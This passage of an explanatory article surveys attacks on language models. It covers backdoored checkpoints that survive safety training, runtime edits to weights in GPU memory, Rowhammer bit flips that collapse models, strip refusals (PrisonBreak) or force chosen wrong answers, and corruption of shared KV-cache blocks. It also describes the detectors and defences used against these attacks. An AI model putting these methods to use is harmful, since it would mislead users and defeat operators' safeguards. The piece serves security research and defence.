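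Further training doesn't reliably remove such behaviour. Zeng and colleagues cite 2024 work in which backdoors that researchers introduced by fine-tuning survived later safety training, and a 2026 study in which backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived clean post-training. Both results concern behaviour learned from data, so they don't show how long an edit to seven neurons would last. Still, a business can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded checkpoint on its own clean data makes the model safe.

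Closed-weight models are not distributed through public hubs, but they have their own supply chain. The main threat there is an insider with write access, who could edit the weights before release. Every customer would then get the altered model directly from its developer and would have no clean public copy to compare it with.

Song Tae-seop (2026), reporting for the Korean news site Wikitree, wrote that no misuse of Lazarus had been observed. Devising such an attack may now take less skill, though. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, discovered the core idea on its own in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. Microsoft passed the finding to security teams inside and outside the company, and the researchers spent the following months testing it and developing defences.

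### Finding the edit

Lazarus doesn't set weights to zero and, once refined, hardly worsens the model's predictions, so it shows neither of the signs that Banerjee and Aarne expected defenders to use to catch crude changes to weights. But the neurons it edits tend to have weights that look odd beside those of their neighbours.

To test how useful that sign is, Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They gave two AI models one checkpoint at a time and up to two hours to inspect it, without a clean original or any hint about where to look.

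| AI auditor | Edited checkpoints judged tampered | Edited checkpoints judged clean | Clean checkpoints judged tampered | Clean checkpoints judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases the auditor reached no decision. GPT-6 Astra almost never raised a false alarm, but it never cleared a model either, so it is little help to someone who needs to know whether a download is safe. Opus 5.5 did clear models, including 47 that had been edited. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presents the threat as one that frontier agents can detect. That is true for most of these checkpoints, but a good many went undetected.

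The researchers then built a simple statistical detector from the auditors' methods and their own knowledge of the attack. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (10%). If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public hub were edited, the detector would wrongly flag about 97 clean checkpoints for every edited one on the hub. That many false alarms would be a serious nuisance, but they might be acceptable if the detector were only a first filter, with a slower check for whatever it flags.

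All the edited checkpoints also came from the same attack on the same three models, and the detector was trained on some of them and tested on the rest. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that its performance on other kinds of edit is unknown. An edit to a shared mechanism might make many small changes across several layers, so that no single neuron would necessarily stand out.

A defender who has the original checkpoint can detect the attack more easily, because the attack changes a few neurons by a lot, whereas fine-tuning and compression change many weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that hubs and vendors compare every modified model with its stated base model. They also recommend that hubs scan checkpoints with AI agents, test their agent platforms against deliberately backdoored models, and display each model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it.

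They assume that some bad checkpoints will get through, and advise businesses and users to choose official releases with a traceable history, keep passwords and production systems out of an agent's reach, log what the agent does, and require a person's approval before it runs commands or sends data out. They add that a checkpoint's popularity is not evidence that it is safe.

This is sensible advice for stopping an agent from running a stranger's program, but it would do much less against misattribution. A model that summarises a lease needs no passwords and runs no commands, so tight permissions don't stop it from naming the wrong party, and its log would show a routine summary. To catch the error, the person approving an action would have to compare the summary with the lease.

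### Tampering beneath the model

Comparing checkpoints works because the edit is in the file. But a server copies the weights from the file into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, and uses that copy for as long as the model runs. Someone who changes only that copy leaves the file unchanged.

Eclypsium, a firm that specialises in firmware (the software built into hardware), published its research on this kind of tampering on 29 October 2026. Geller (2026) summarises the argument in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. A running model depends on layers of software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and an attacker who controls any of these has an opportunity to bias the model's answers. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

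Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), written with Nvidia, describes a joint demonstration of how a compromise at this level could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Lyngaas (2026) covered the research for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reporting that hacked hardware could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

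Other claims go further and describe possible effects. In a passage that Geller quotes, Eclypsium says "a subtle runtime change could bias the model toward weakening certificate validation", a check that software uses to confirm the identity of the system it connects to. The passage also mentions choosing unsafe software components and writing insecure code. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) adds the spread of misinformation as another possibility.

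Getting into the machine and making the model err in a chosen way are separate problems. Eclypsium's work is most relevant to the first, because it identifies ways to gain write access that don't involve the model file or the developer's staff. An intruder who can overwrite any weight still has to know which ones to change, since random changes would more likely produce gibberish than a plausible preference for insecure code.

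Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers for tampering. Its marketing says leading AI cloud providers use the platform. That doesn't make the demonstration wrong, and Nvidia's involvement adds some credibility, since its GPUs are part of the hardware in question. But Eclypsium gains if customers take the broader claims about what could happen as seriously as the demonstration.

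A second vendor has tested an attack in its laboratory that both gets into a machine and edits the model's weights. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a malicious Python module that used rank-one editing to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. They argue that most security tools would miss this because they monitor the computer's main processor rather than the GPU. Their employer, Stealthium, sells a sensor that traces each GPU operation back to the code that launched it. They used the attack to show how the sensor detects tampering, so this too is a company's test of its own product.

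The two kinds of tampering call for different defences.

| Question for the defender | Edited checkpoint | Weights changed in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the altered model? | Everyone who runs that checkpoint | Everyone whose requests reach the affected machine |
| Does comparing the file with a clean original reveal it? | Yes, if a trustworthy original exists | No |
| Does reloading the model remove it? | No | Yes, until something makes the change again |
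| What can an investigator examine later? | The file | Memory, if nobody has restarted the machine, and whatever the logs recorded |

A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show that the checkpoint on disk is the one the developer released, but not that the GPU is still using those weights an hour later. To confirm that, a defender has to check the weights in memory or watch for operations that write to them. Weights normally stay the same while a model answers questions, so an unexplained write should be easier to notice then than during training, when they change constantly.

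Restarting the machine is an easy precaution against a one-off change, but it destroys the evidence. It also fails if a malicious module or driver loads with the model and makes the same edit again. Compromised firmware can be worse, because it may survive even a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

A large service normally spreads its traffic over many machines, so a change in one machine's memory might affect only some requests. A customer who got a wrong summary and asked again might reach a different machine and get a correct one. Since language models vary their answers, the customer would probably assume the first was an ordinary mistake. To find the cause, the provider would need to know which machine produced each answer and notice that the bad ones came from the same machine.

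## Bit flips in memory and the comparison with fault injection

Eclypsium and Stealthium both described attackers whose software or firmware gains the ability to write to a model's memory. A program can sometimes change memory it has no permission to access, by physically disturbing the chip until a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse. Deliberately causing a physical error to change what a computer calculates is called fault injection. Cryptographers have studied it since the 1990s, and their best-known result is a natural comparison for an attack in which one small change to a model misleads everyone who uses it.

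### One wrong signature

In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton showed that a single faulty calculation can expose an RSA key. RSA is a widely used system for encrypting and signing messages, and its security depends on keeping two prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, secret. Their product $N = pq$ is public, but anyone who learns either prime can work out the private key.

To sign a message quickly, many devices do the calculation twice with smaller numbers. One half keeps only remainders after division by $p$, the other only remainders after division by $q$, and the device combines the two into a signature $S$. If an error spoils only the $p$ half, the wrong signature $S'$ still leaves the right remainder after division by $q$. The difference between the two signatures is then a multiple of $q$ but not of $p$, so

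$$\gcd(S - S',\, N) = q$$

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer can find almost instantly even for enormous numbers.

If $p = 5$ and $q = 11$, then $N = 55$. With a public exponent of 3, the correct signature on the message 2 is 18, because $18^3 = 5832$ leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 55. The two halves of this signature are its remainders after division by 5 and 11, which are 3 and 7. If one flipped bit turns the 3 (11 in binary) into a 2 (10 in binary), the device combines 2 with 7 and outputs the signature 7. Subtracting this faulty signature from the correct one gives $18 - 7 = 11$, which is the secret prime $q$.

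Arjen Lenstra pointed out soon afterwards that an attacker who knows the message doesn't need the correct signature. Here $7^3 - 2 = 341$, and the greatest common divisor of 341 and 55 is again 11.

The attacker also doesn't have to control the error. If the 3 had become a 0, a 1 or a 4, the same subtraction would have revealed the same prime. A small fault has a large and predictable effect because every step of the calculation has a known role and algebra determines the result when one half goes wrong. A simple defence is for the device to check each signature with the public key before releasing it and discard the wrong ones.

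### What one bit can do to a weight

In a language model, the effect of a flipped bit depends heavily on where the bit sits within a weight. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit $s$, an exponent $E$ and a mantissa $m$ that holds the remaining digits. In the common 32-bit format, the value is

$$(-1)^s \times 1.m \times 2^{E-127}$$

For 0.5, the sign bit and mantissa are zero and $E$ is 126. Most language models now run in one of two 16-bit formats, which divide their bits differently, so flipping the bit at the same position can do different amounts of damage.

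| Bit flipped in 0.5 | 32-bit | 16-bit half precision | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 32,768 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest mantissa bit | rises by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | rises by about 0.0005 | rises by about 0.004 |

Some models store weights as 8-bit integers instead. These range only from −128 to 127 before scaling, so flipping a single bit can't produce an extremely large number.

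A layer multiplies a list of inputs $x$ by a table of weights to get a list of outputs $y$. If a flip changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $\delta$, then

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i + \delta x_j$$

Suppose $x_j$ is only 0.01. In half precision, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes $y_i$ by about 328, which could be far larger than everything else in the stream, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes it by about 0.000005. Because tokens from every request can pass through the same table, the harm from a flip can continue until somebody reloads the model.

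Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Invisible Hands* that randomly corrupting bits does not disrupt a language model's performance. An attacker therefore has to know which bits matter, as well as having a way to flip them.

### Rowhammer

Attackers usually flip bits in memory with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. A program that accesses some rows very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. The program never writes to those neighbouring rows, so the operating system's permissions don't stop it.

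Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, trace the idea of bit-flip attacks back to experiments on smart-card memory in 1997. Kim and colleagues demonstrated Rowhammer systematically in 2014. Rowhammer made the attack much cheaper because it uses software instead of the lasers, electromagnetic probes or voltage control that earlier methods needed.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar later produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in a GPU's memory, on an Nvidia RTX A6000 (*GPUHammer*, 2025). They used the flips to damage neural networks belonging to another user of the same card.

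### Three outcomes

Researchers have attacked language models with bit flips for different purposes. In *SBFA* (2025), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan tried to make models useless. In *PrisonBreak* (2024), Coalson, Woo and colleagues tried to make them answer harmful requests. In *TFL* (2026), Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan tried to make them give chosen wrong answers to chosen questions.

| | SBFA | PrisonBreak | TFL |
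|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Collapse | Loss of refusals | Chosen wrong answers |
| Models | 7, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | 10, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | 3, with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
| Bits flipped | Usually 1 | 5 to 25 | Fewer than 50 |
| Assumed knowledge | The model's design and exact weights | The same, though a close relative of the model sometimes suffices | The model's design and exact weights |
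| How the flips happened | Simulated | Simulated for all 10 models, physically produced for 5 | Simulated |

In a simulated attack, researchers change bits in the model's weights directly and measure the effect on the model. This shows what the flips would do, but not whether Rowhammer could produce them. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and an attacker needs the target bit to be stored in one of them.

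### Collapse

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the seven models in the SBFA study scored between 53% and 77% in the bfloat16 format. After one bit flip, all seven scored zero. Their scores also fell to zero, from between 83% and 96%, on SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

The scoring here required an exact match with the correct answer, so a model producing gibberish would score zero, below the 25% or 50% it could get by guessing. An accuracy near zero therefore doesn't mean that the model was reliably giving a particular wrong answer, as it did in Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments, where the model named the other person's city. The same three researchers later wrote in the TFL paper that attacks like SBFA typically produce nonsensical or obviously corrupted output, which users can easily detect.

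SBFA is called "sneaky" only because the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a scan for extreme values would miss it. The cause is therefore hard to find, but anyone using the model would notice at once that something was wrong.

In bfloat16, the researchers found between 8 and 53 bits per model that could push its MMLU score below chance when flipped alone. Integer weights gave a little more protection. When the attack could flip bits only in those weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three tests used between three and seven.

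*Invisible Hands* more directly addresses the concern that one change could affect every application. Almalky and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only a model's architecture and can study a public model of the same design. They tested six open models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, and report that bit flips at the same sequence of locations worked across different tasks and after fine-tuning. An attacker who found the locations once wouldn't have to search again for each business using the model.

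That is a shared weakness, but the feared attack requires more. The flips either made the model worse at everything or, in an alternative version, pushed it to give every input the same label. The second kind of error is coherent but very easy to notice, as when a classifier calls every film review positive.

Yan and colleagues claim more precise effects. They flipped single bits in compressed files of Qwen and DeepSeek models, and sorted the results into factual errors, weak reasoning and harmful replies. When they chose flips to cause factual errors, 85.6% of responses contained factual or logical mistakes. When they chose flips to cause harmful replies, 91.2% of responses bypassed the model's safety training.

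But the models that gave harmful replies had also largely broken down, with an average accuracy of 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. The factual errors followed no particular pattern, and there is no sign that a flip made the model consistently confuse one party with another.

Yan and colleagues also report a physical attack that flipped the intended bit with 100% success, in as little as 31.7 seconds, and cut a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero. The attacker must first gain access to the victim's machine and run a program there, although Yan and colleagues call the attack remote. The success rate is surprising because other Rowhammer researchers have had to work around a limited number of weak cells.

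### Loss of refusals

PrisonBreak is better evidence that a few flips can change what a model does while leaving most of its abilities intact. Coalson and colleagues gave each of ten models 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the requests before the attack and 89.6% afterwards, while their accuracy on ordinary tests fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

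Larger size did not protect models from the attack. Llama 3 70B answered 98% of the harmful requests after 18 bit flips. More elaborate safety training helped slightly. Vicuna models, which had the simplest safety training, needed between 5 and 20 flips, while the other models needed between 13 and 25.

A simpler version of the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by 15.5 points on average, and the models it altered often just repeated themselves. The HarmBench classifier still counted many of these empty replies as harmful, apparently because they didn't refuse. Coalson and colleagues warn that this inflates the simpler attack's success rate. They found that their full attack produced few repetitive replies, and that those still contained harmful content.

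Coalson and colleagues then physically flipped the bits for five models on an A6000 GPU. The attack success rate was between 69% and 91%, although they had only two usable memory locations. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, and the card's error-correcting memory had to be off. They say operators often leave it off because it can take up to 6% of the memory and slow the card by up to 10%.

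An attacker without the exact weights could sometimes use another model to find which bits to flip, but only if the two models were closely related. Bits found on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3 8B gave a success rate of 70% on the finished model, compared with 87% for bits found on the finished model itself. Bits found on Vicuna 7B v1.5, a model built from Llama 2, gave 49% on Llama 2 7B. Flips transferred between two versions of Vicuna with different pretraining barely raised the success rate, from 18.2% with no attack to 19.5%.

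This transfers much less well than the damage in *Invisible Hands*. The two studies differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that an attack that breaks a model would survive retraining better than one that adds a particular new behaviour.

PrisonBreak, the most successful bit-flip attack on a shared behaviour, doesn't appear to work by disabling the refusal direction, the shared mechanism that researchers know best. Coalson and colleagues looked at the models' activations and found no suppression of refusals. PrisonBreak was also more effective than a published method that removes the direction by editing billions of weights, which reached 79.8% on average. A defender who monitored only the refusal direction might therefore not notice the attack.

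### Chosen wrong answers

TFL comes closest to misattribution. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then flips bits until the model gives that answer, while trying to keep its other answers correct. In the researchers' example, a model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly.

Guo and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, according to *Targeted Bit-Flip Output Control*, an entry in the vulnerability database of the AI-testing company Promptfoo. They took questions from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge; GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems; and DROP, where the answer depends on a passage in the prompt. They report that the attack succeeded with fewer than 50 bit flips and damaged unrelated answers less than earlier attacks did.

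DROP is an interesting inclusion because answering questions about a passage is closer to reading a lease than recalling a president is. Even so, the attacker chose each question and its false answer beforehand, so the flips cause a few particular mistakes. To swap the parties in every lease, they would have to cause the intended mistake on documents the attacker has never seen.

Like a backdoor, TFL leaves most of a model's answers unchanged, which makes it harder to detect but limits its reach. Guo and colleagues mention another attack, SilentStriker, that makes a model wrong in general while keeping its language fluent. SilentStriker affects more answers, but they class it as untargeted, meaning that the attacker doesn't control what the wrong answers are.

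### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

When GPUHammer appeared, Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors. ECC stopped GPUHammer. In August 2026, Lin, Qu, Aditya Rajeev and Saileshwar, all at the University of Toronto, disclosed GPUThor, a stronger Rowhammer attack that can get past ECC.

GPUThor produced bit flips on all four Nvidia workstation cards tested, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 for the earlier GPUHammer attack.

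The attacker must be able to run code on the GPU but doesn't need special privileges. They could be another customer sharing the card, or someone who supplied an untrusted program that runs on a single-user machine. Someone who can only send prompts to a model doesn't have this access.

ECC still stopped most of the errors. On these cards, it corrects one flipped bit in a protected chunk of memory and detects two. When three bits flip in the same chunk, it can change them to the wrong value without reporting an error. A day-long test on one section of an A6000's memory with ECC on produced 11 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one silent error. Each detected error stopped every program on the card and made the card unusable until a reset.

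These odds are poor for an attacker who wants to alter a language model unnoticed. ECC repairs any flip that is alone in its chunk, and PrisonBreak's 5 to 25 flips are spread across different weights, so it would repair most of them. The rare silent error occurs where several weak cells happen to lie together, which is unlikely to be at a weight useful to the attacker. A card that crashes about once every two hours also attracts attention.

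More worryingly, the researchers also used GPUThor to take control of the host computer from an ordinary program while ECC was on. The Hacker News describes this takeover on the A6000, while The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it worked on all four cards and gave the program read and write access to any memory. An attacker with that access doesn't need to hit a particular weight by luck, but still has to know what to change.

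None of the confirmed cards uses HBM, the stacked memory in Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs. CyberInsider (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, the same attack produced no flips on the HBM2e devices tested, and The Next Web reports that the researchers found none on HBM. Lin and colleagues had also seen no flips on an A100, an HBM data-centre card, during their work on GPUHammer.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that data centres are safe. When one attack fails to produce flips, a better one may still succeed, and GPUThor improved on GPUHammer a year later. The Next Web also cites a report that the takeover could work on A100 cards because they use the same class of error correction, though an attacker would presumably first have to produce flips in the A100's memory.

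Some data-centre GPUs use the same type of memory as the confirmed cards. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, warned its members that its machines had included Nvidia's A10. Nvidia has not identified the A10 as vulnerable.

The researchers advise operators not to share a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, to restrict untrusted code and to watch the counters that record memory errors. They say operators should treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. Nvidia recommends keeping ECC on and combining it with hardware isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach. OSG adds that a driver update won't fully solve the problem. The researchers think a complete fix needs new memory hardware, with stronger error correction and better built-in defences against Rowhammer.

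Giving each customer a separate GPU is expensive, and The Next Web points out that some cloud companies' business depends on renting out shared ones. But it would prevent an attacker and victim from running programs on the same GPU, which the PrisonBreak experiment relied on.

### How far the comparison holds

In both RSA and a language model, a local error can have large effects. In SBFA, flipping a single bit ruined models with billions of weights, and one wrong bit in an RSA signature can reveal a key that protects thousands of messages. The two cases are less alike in why the effect is large and whether anyone could have predicted it.

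Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton could predict what a fault would do because each half of the calculation has one function. Changing a model weight usually affects many unrelated computations, because the input $x_j$ that the weight multiplies tends to carry a mixture of features. Researchers mostly learn what a flip does by trying it on a copy of the model.

The effects of bit flips also don't simply add up. Coalson and colleagues found that two flips that each helped the attack on their own could stop helping when combined, because the first had already changed how the model behaved. An attacker who wants a language model to stay fluent but be wrong in one particular way has to be very precise, whereas in RSA any error confined to the $p$ half of the computation reveals $q$.

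The attackers also have different goals. An attacker who induces a wrong RSA signature uses it to learn about the key. With a language model, the wrong output is itself the goal. The attacker doesn't need to see it, but other people have to read it and believe it.

Language models are harder to defend in one respect, because no quick calculation can check a summary of a lease the way a device can verify an RSA signature. The defender can instead compare the weights in memory with a clean copy, which would reveal a flipped bit even if the model's answers seemed plausible.

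### Sensitive weights or known mechanisms

SBFA, PrisonBreak, TFL and *Invisible Hands* all looked for weights whose corruption would have the desired effect. None started from an already identified mechanism, such as the binding labels, and looked for ways to corrupt it. Yan and colleagues found that different regions of a model's file tended to produce different kinds of failure, but a region of millions of weights is far too coarse to count as a mechanism.

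The nearest thing to a counterexample is Lin, Zheng and colleagues' *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026). It concerns mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their layers into many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token. The researchers found that some experts were especially active when a model was about to end its reply, and used bit flips to make the router avoid them.

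With those experts disabled, replies ran longer, sometimes up to the length limit. When the researchers disabled the experts directly, switching off fewer than four on average made the output 5,912% longer on average, or about 60 times its normal length, across their four main models. Switching off 50 random experts had far less effect. The researchers also carried out the attack with bit flips on four models, assuming that Rowhammer could produce those flips in a real system. The attack was meant to increase the bill of a customer who pays by the token.

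Ending a reply is a shared function in a fairly strong sense, because every task requires it. The researchers identified what the experts did before choosing which bits to flip, and the effect appeared in classification, summarising and question answering. This is the best evidence so far that someone can identify a shared function and then attack it with bit flips.

*JITterFlip* also exploits a shared component, but one outside the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) physically flipped a single bit in the software that determines how a GPU carries out a model's computations. Depending on the bit, four models either produced gibberish or gave exactly the right output 97 to 125 times more slowly. The attacker needed to know the serving software, but nothing about the model.

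This is closer to the RSA case than any of the attacks on weights are. The flipped bit belongs to an instruction with a known role in an ordinary program, so the researchers could work out what kind of effect to expect, and that effect carried over from one model to another. But the program handles computations without regard to what they mean, and no part of it deals with landlords and tenants, so flipping a bit there offers no obvious way to swap them.

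Groundhog suppressed a function, which is easier than redirecting one. Suppression was enough because a model that can't end its reply keeps writing. If a model can't tell its binding labels apart, it only guesses who is who. Feng and Steinhardt had to swap the labels to get reliable misattribution, and no published bit-flip attack has done anything comparable. Bit flips can also corrupt the activations that a server caches, which hold the model's bindings for a particular text.

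## Corrupted cache blocks shared between users

A change to a model's activations normally affects only one run, because the server discards them when the run ends. But servers save some activations and reuse them for other users' requests, so an error in a saved copy can affect later runs even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### What the server saves

The list $k_s$ that an attention head reads from each earlier token $s$ during a lookback is that token's key. Once the keys have given each earlier token a weight $w_s$, the head adds up a second list from each of those tokens, its value $v_s$, in proportion to the weights:

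$$\mathrm{head} = \sum_s w_s v_s$$

In the cloakroom comparison, the key is the half of the ticket pinned to the coat, and the value is the coat.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, usually in GPU memory, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token of a reply.

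Different requests can share these stored results. Most applications put the same instructions, called the system prompt, before every user's message. The keys and values for that prompt are the same each time, so the server can compute them once and reuse them for every request. This technique, called prefix caching, makes replies faster and cheaper. OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95%.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, the software identifies each block by a hash of its own tokens and all the tokens before it. A request can reuse a block only if its text matches from the very first token to the end of that block.

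Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KVCache Cache in the Wild*, studied real traffic on Alibaba's cloud. With unlimited storage, the cache could have supplied 54% of the blocks needed for business customers' requests, largely because each customer's programs send the same system prompt every time. But customers rarely reused each other's blocks, apparently because they write their own prompts. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) reports that 99% of reuse between separate coding-agent sessions was of system prompts and tool descriptions.

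Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's guide both state that caches are not shared between organisations. On these services, a corrupted block could affect everyone who uses one customer's chatbot, but not the users of another customer's.

A shared cache block is stored data that a server reuses across users, whereas a shared mechanism is a computation that a model reuses across tasks, such as binding, which matches names to facts. Corrupting a block doesn't change the mechanism, so the model can still match names to facts correctly in any request that doesn't read that block.

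### Which requests a damaged block reaches

Suppose one server handles 1,000 requests, of which 500 go to a first assistant, 300 to a second and 200 to a third. The first two assistants belong to the same company, and their system prompts open with the same 32 tokens, which fill blocks 1 and 2. The first assistant's prompt continues in block 3 and the second's in block 4. The third assistant has a completely different prompt, in blocks 5 and 6.

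| Damaged block | Requests that read it | Requests that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 800 | 200 |
| 3 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 300 | 700 |
| 5 or 6 | 200 | 800 |

A changed weight could affect all 1,000 requests. Damage to a cache block also stays on one machine. OpenAI, for example, keeps cached results on individual machines, so a request sent to another machine would not read the damaged copy.

### One flipped bit in a system prompt

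Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, tested the effects of corrupting shared cache blocks. They ran vLLM with two open-weight 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Every request began with the same system prompt of about 103 tokens, followed by a different user's question.

The researchers used software to flip one bit of one randomly chosen number among the prompt's cached values. This was a tiny change, since a block in Qwen3-8B holds roughly 1.2 million 16-bit numbers (about 2.25 MiB). They made the models always pick the highest-scoring token. Without a flip, the replies were identical from run to run, so any difference had to come from the flip.

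In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B covering all 16 bit positions, an average of about 45% of the requests that read the damaged prompt got a different reply. The share ranged from 20% for the lowest mantissa bit to 92% for the top exponent bit.

Yamamoto and Matsuura name three properties of the fault. The first is silent divergence, where the replies change but stay fluent. This usually happened at 13 of the 16 bit positions. In one reply, "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". The main exception was the top exponent bit, which produced incoherent or repetitive text in 127 of 150 trials.

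They call the second property selective propagation. In 120 further trials, they sent requests with two different system prompts and damaged the cached data for only one of the prompts. Replies to requests with the other prompt never changed, although those requests used the same weights and attention heads. This is good evidence that the fault corrupted shared data and didn't affect the model's shared mechanisms.

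The third, persistent accumulation, means the number of changed replies keeps growing while the block stays in the cache. In 240 runs across both models, the researchers sent 100 requests after each flip. The rate of changed replies showed no sign of falling, and the damaged block was still in the cache at every check. Flipping the top mantissa bit changed about half of all replies (52% in Qwen and 47% in DeepSeek).

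A hundred requests is a short test for a busy service. In the Alibaba traffic from business customers, 99% of blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, but the longest-lived were still in use after 20 hours. If one machine received ten requests a second, 720,000 requests could read a block in that time.

Yamamoto and Matsuura's claim that this combination has "no analogue in weight corruption" is true of the selective reach but less true of the other two properties. Attacks on weights such as PrisonBreak and TFL also leave a model fluent, and their effects last until somebody reloads the weights.

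### Changed replies and wrong replies

A changed reply can still be correct, so *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), by the same researchers, measures how often changed replies are wrong. They flipped bits in 30 randomly chosen numbers, one at a time, and looked at questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly before the flip. These are the results for the top mantissa bit.

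| Task | Replies that changed | Replies that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A changed trivia answer is often wrong, but a changed program usually still works because there are many ways to write a correct one. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the scoring rejected some correct answers, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, they put the figure at 47%.

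If block 3 in the earlier example were damaged and the first assistant wrote Python, about 65 of its 500 replies would change, but only one or two would become wrong. If it instead answered questions like those in MMLU-Pro, about 320 would change and 19 would become wrong. Both estimates assume the assistant would have answered every request correctly without the fault.

Some of this variation happens without any fault. Grouping requests into different batches changed 11% of the Python answers but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flipped bit.

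Nearly all the harmful changes were to answers on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without the fault. Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers to each question with no fault present. Questions with at least one wrong sample made up 11% of the trivia set but accounted for all of its harmful changes. This makes the fault hard to notice, because the wrong answers look like the model's ordinary mistakes.

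But Yamamoto and Matsuura rate the effect on integrity as low because the attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers will be. They give the vulnerability an overall severity score of 5.3 out of 10, mainly because a flip in the top exponent bit could make the service useless. The score would be 2.5 if they counted only flips that leave replies fluent.

One test examined whether the model still obeyed a system prompt damaged by a flip. The prompt told the model to politely decline requests for medical advice. After 11 of the 30 flips, the model declined properly but then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. All of these failures came from two of the 100 requests the researchers wrote, so they are weak evidence that flips generally make a model ignore its operator.

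None of the tests looked for swapped parties. If a user pastes in a lease, its names and duties come after the system prompt, in blocks that other users don't normally share. If a company put a long contract in the system prompt for all its staff to ask about, the shared blocks would hold the contract's bindings between names and duties. But a swap requires coordinated changes, and one random flip falls far short of that.

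### Checking blocks before use

vLLM's ordinary block hash can't reveal a flipped bit, because it covers the tokens and not the numbers computed from them. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore added a second hash, calculated from the stored keys and values. The server records it when it caches a block and calculates it again before each reuse. If the two don't match, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the text.

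The check took about 100 lines of code. It caught all 120 flips in a test and raised no false alarms over 3,000 fault-free requests. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference the researchers attribute to noise.

The overhead could be much higher in practice. The researchers sent one request at a time to a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On most servers, each check would have to copy the block out of the GPU's own memory. For a model like Qwen3-8B, a system prompt of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, so the server would copy about 1.4 GiB for every request. They accept that their measurement is a lower bound and suggest calculating the hash on the GPU instead.

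A bit flip that lands just after a check can still affect one batch of requests. During that time, the model might also compute new blocks from the damaged one. Those blocks could pass later checks, because the server would have recorded their hashes after the error had spread to them.

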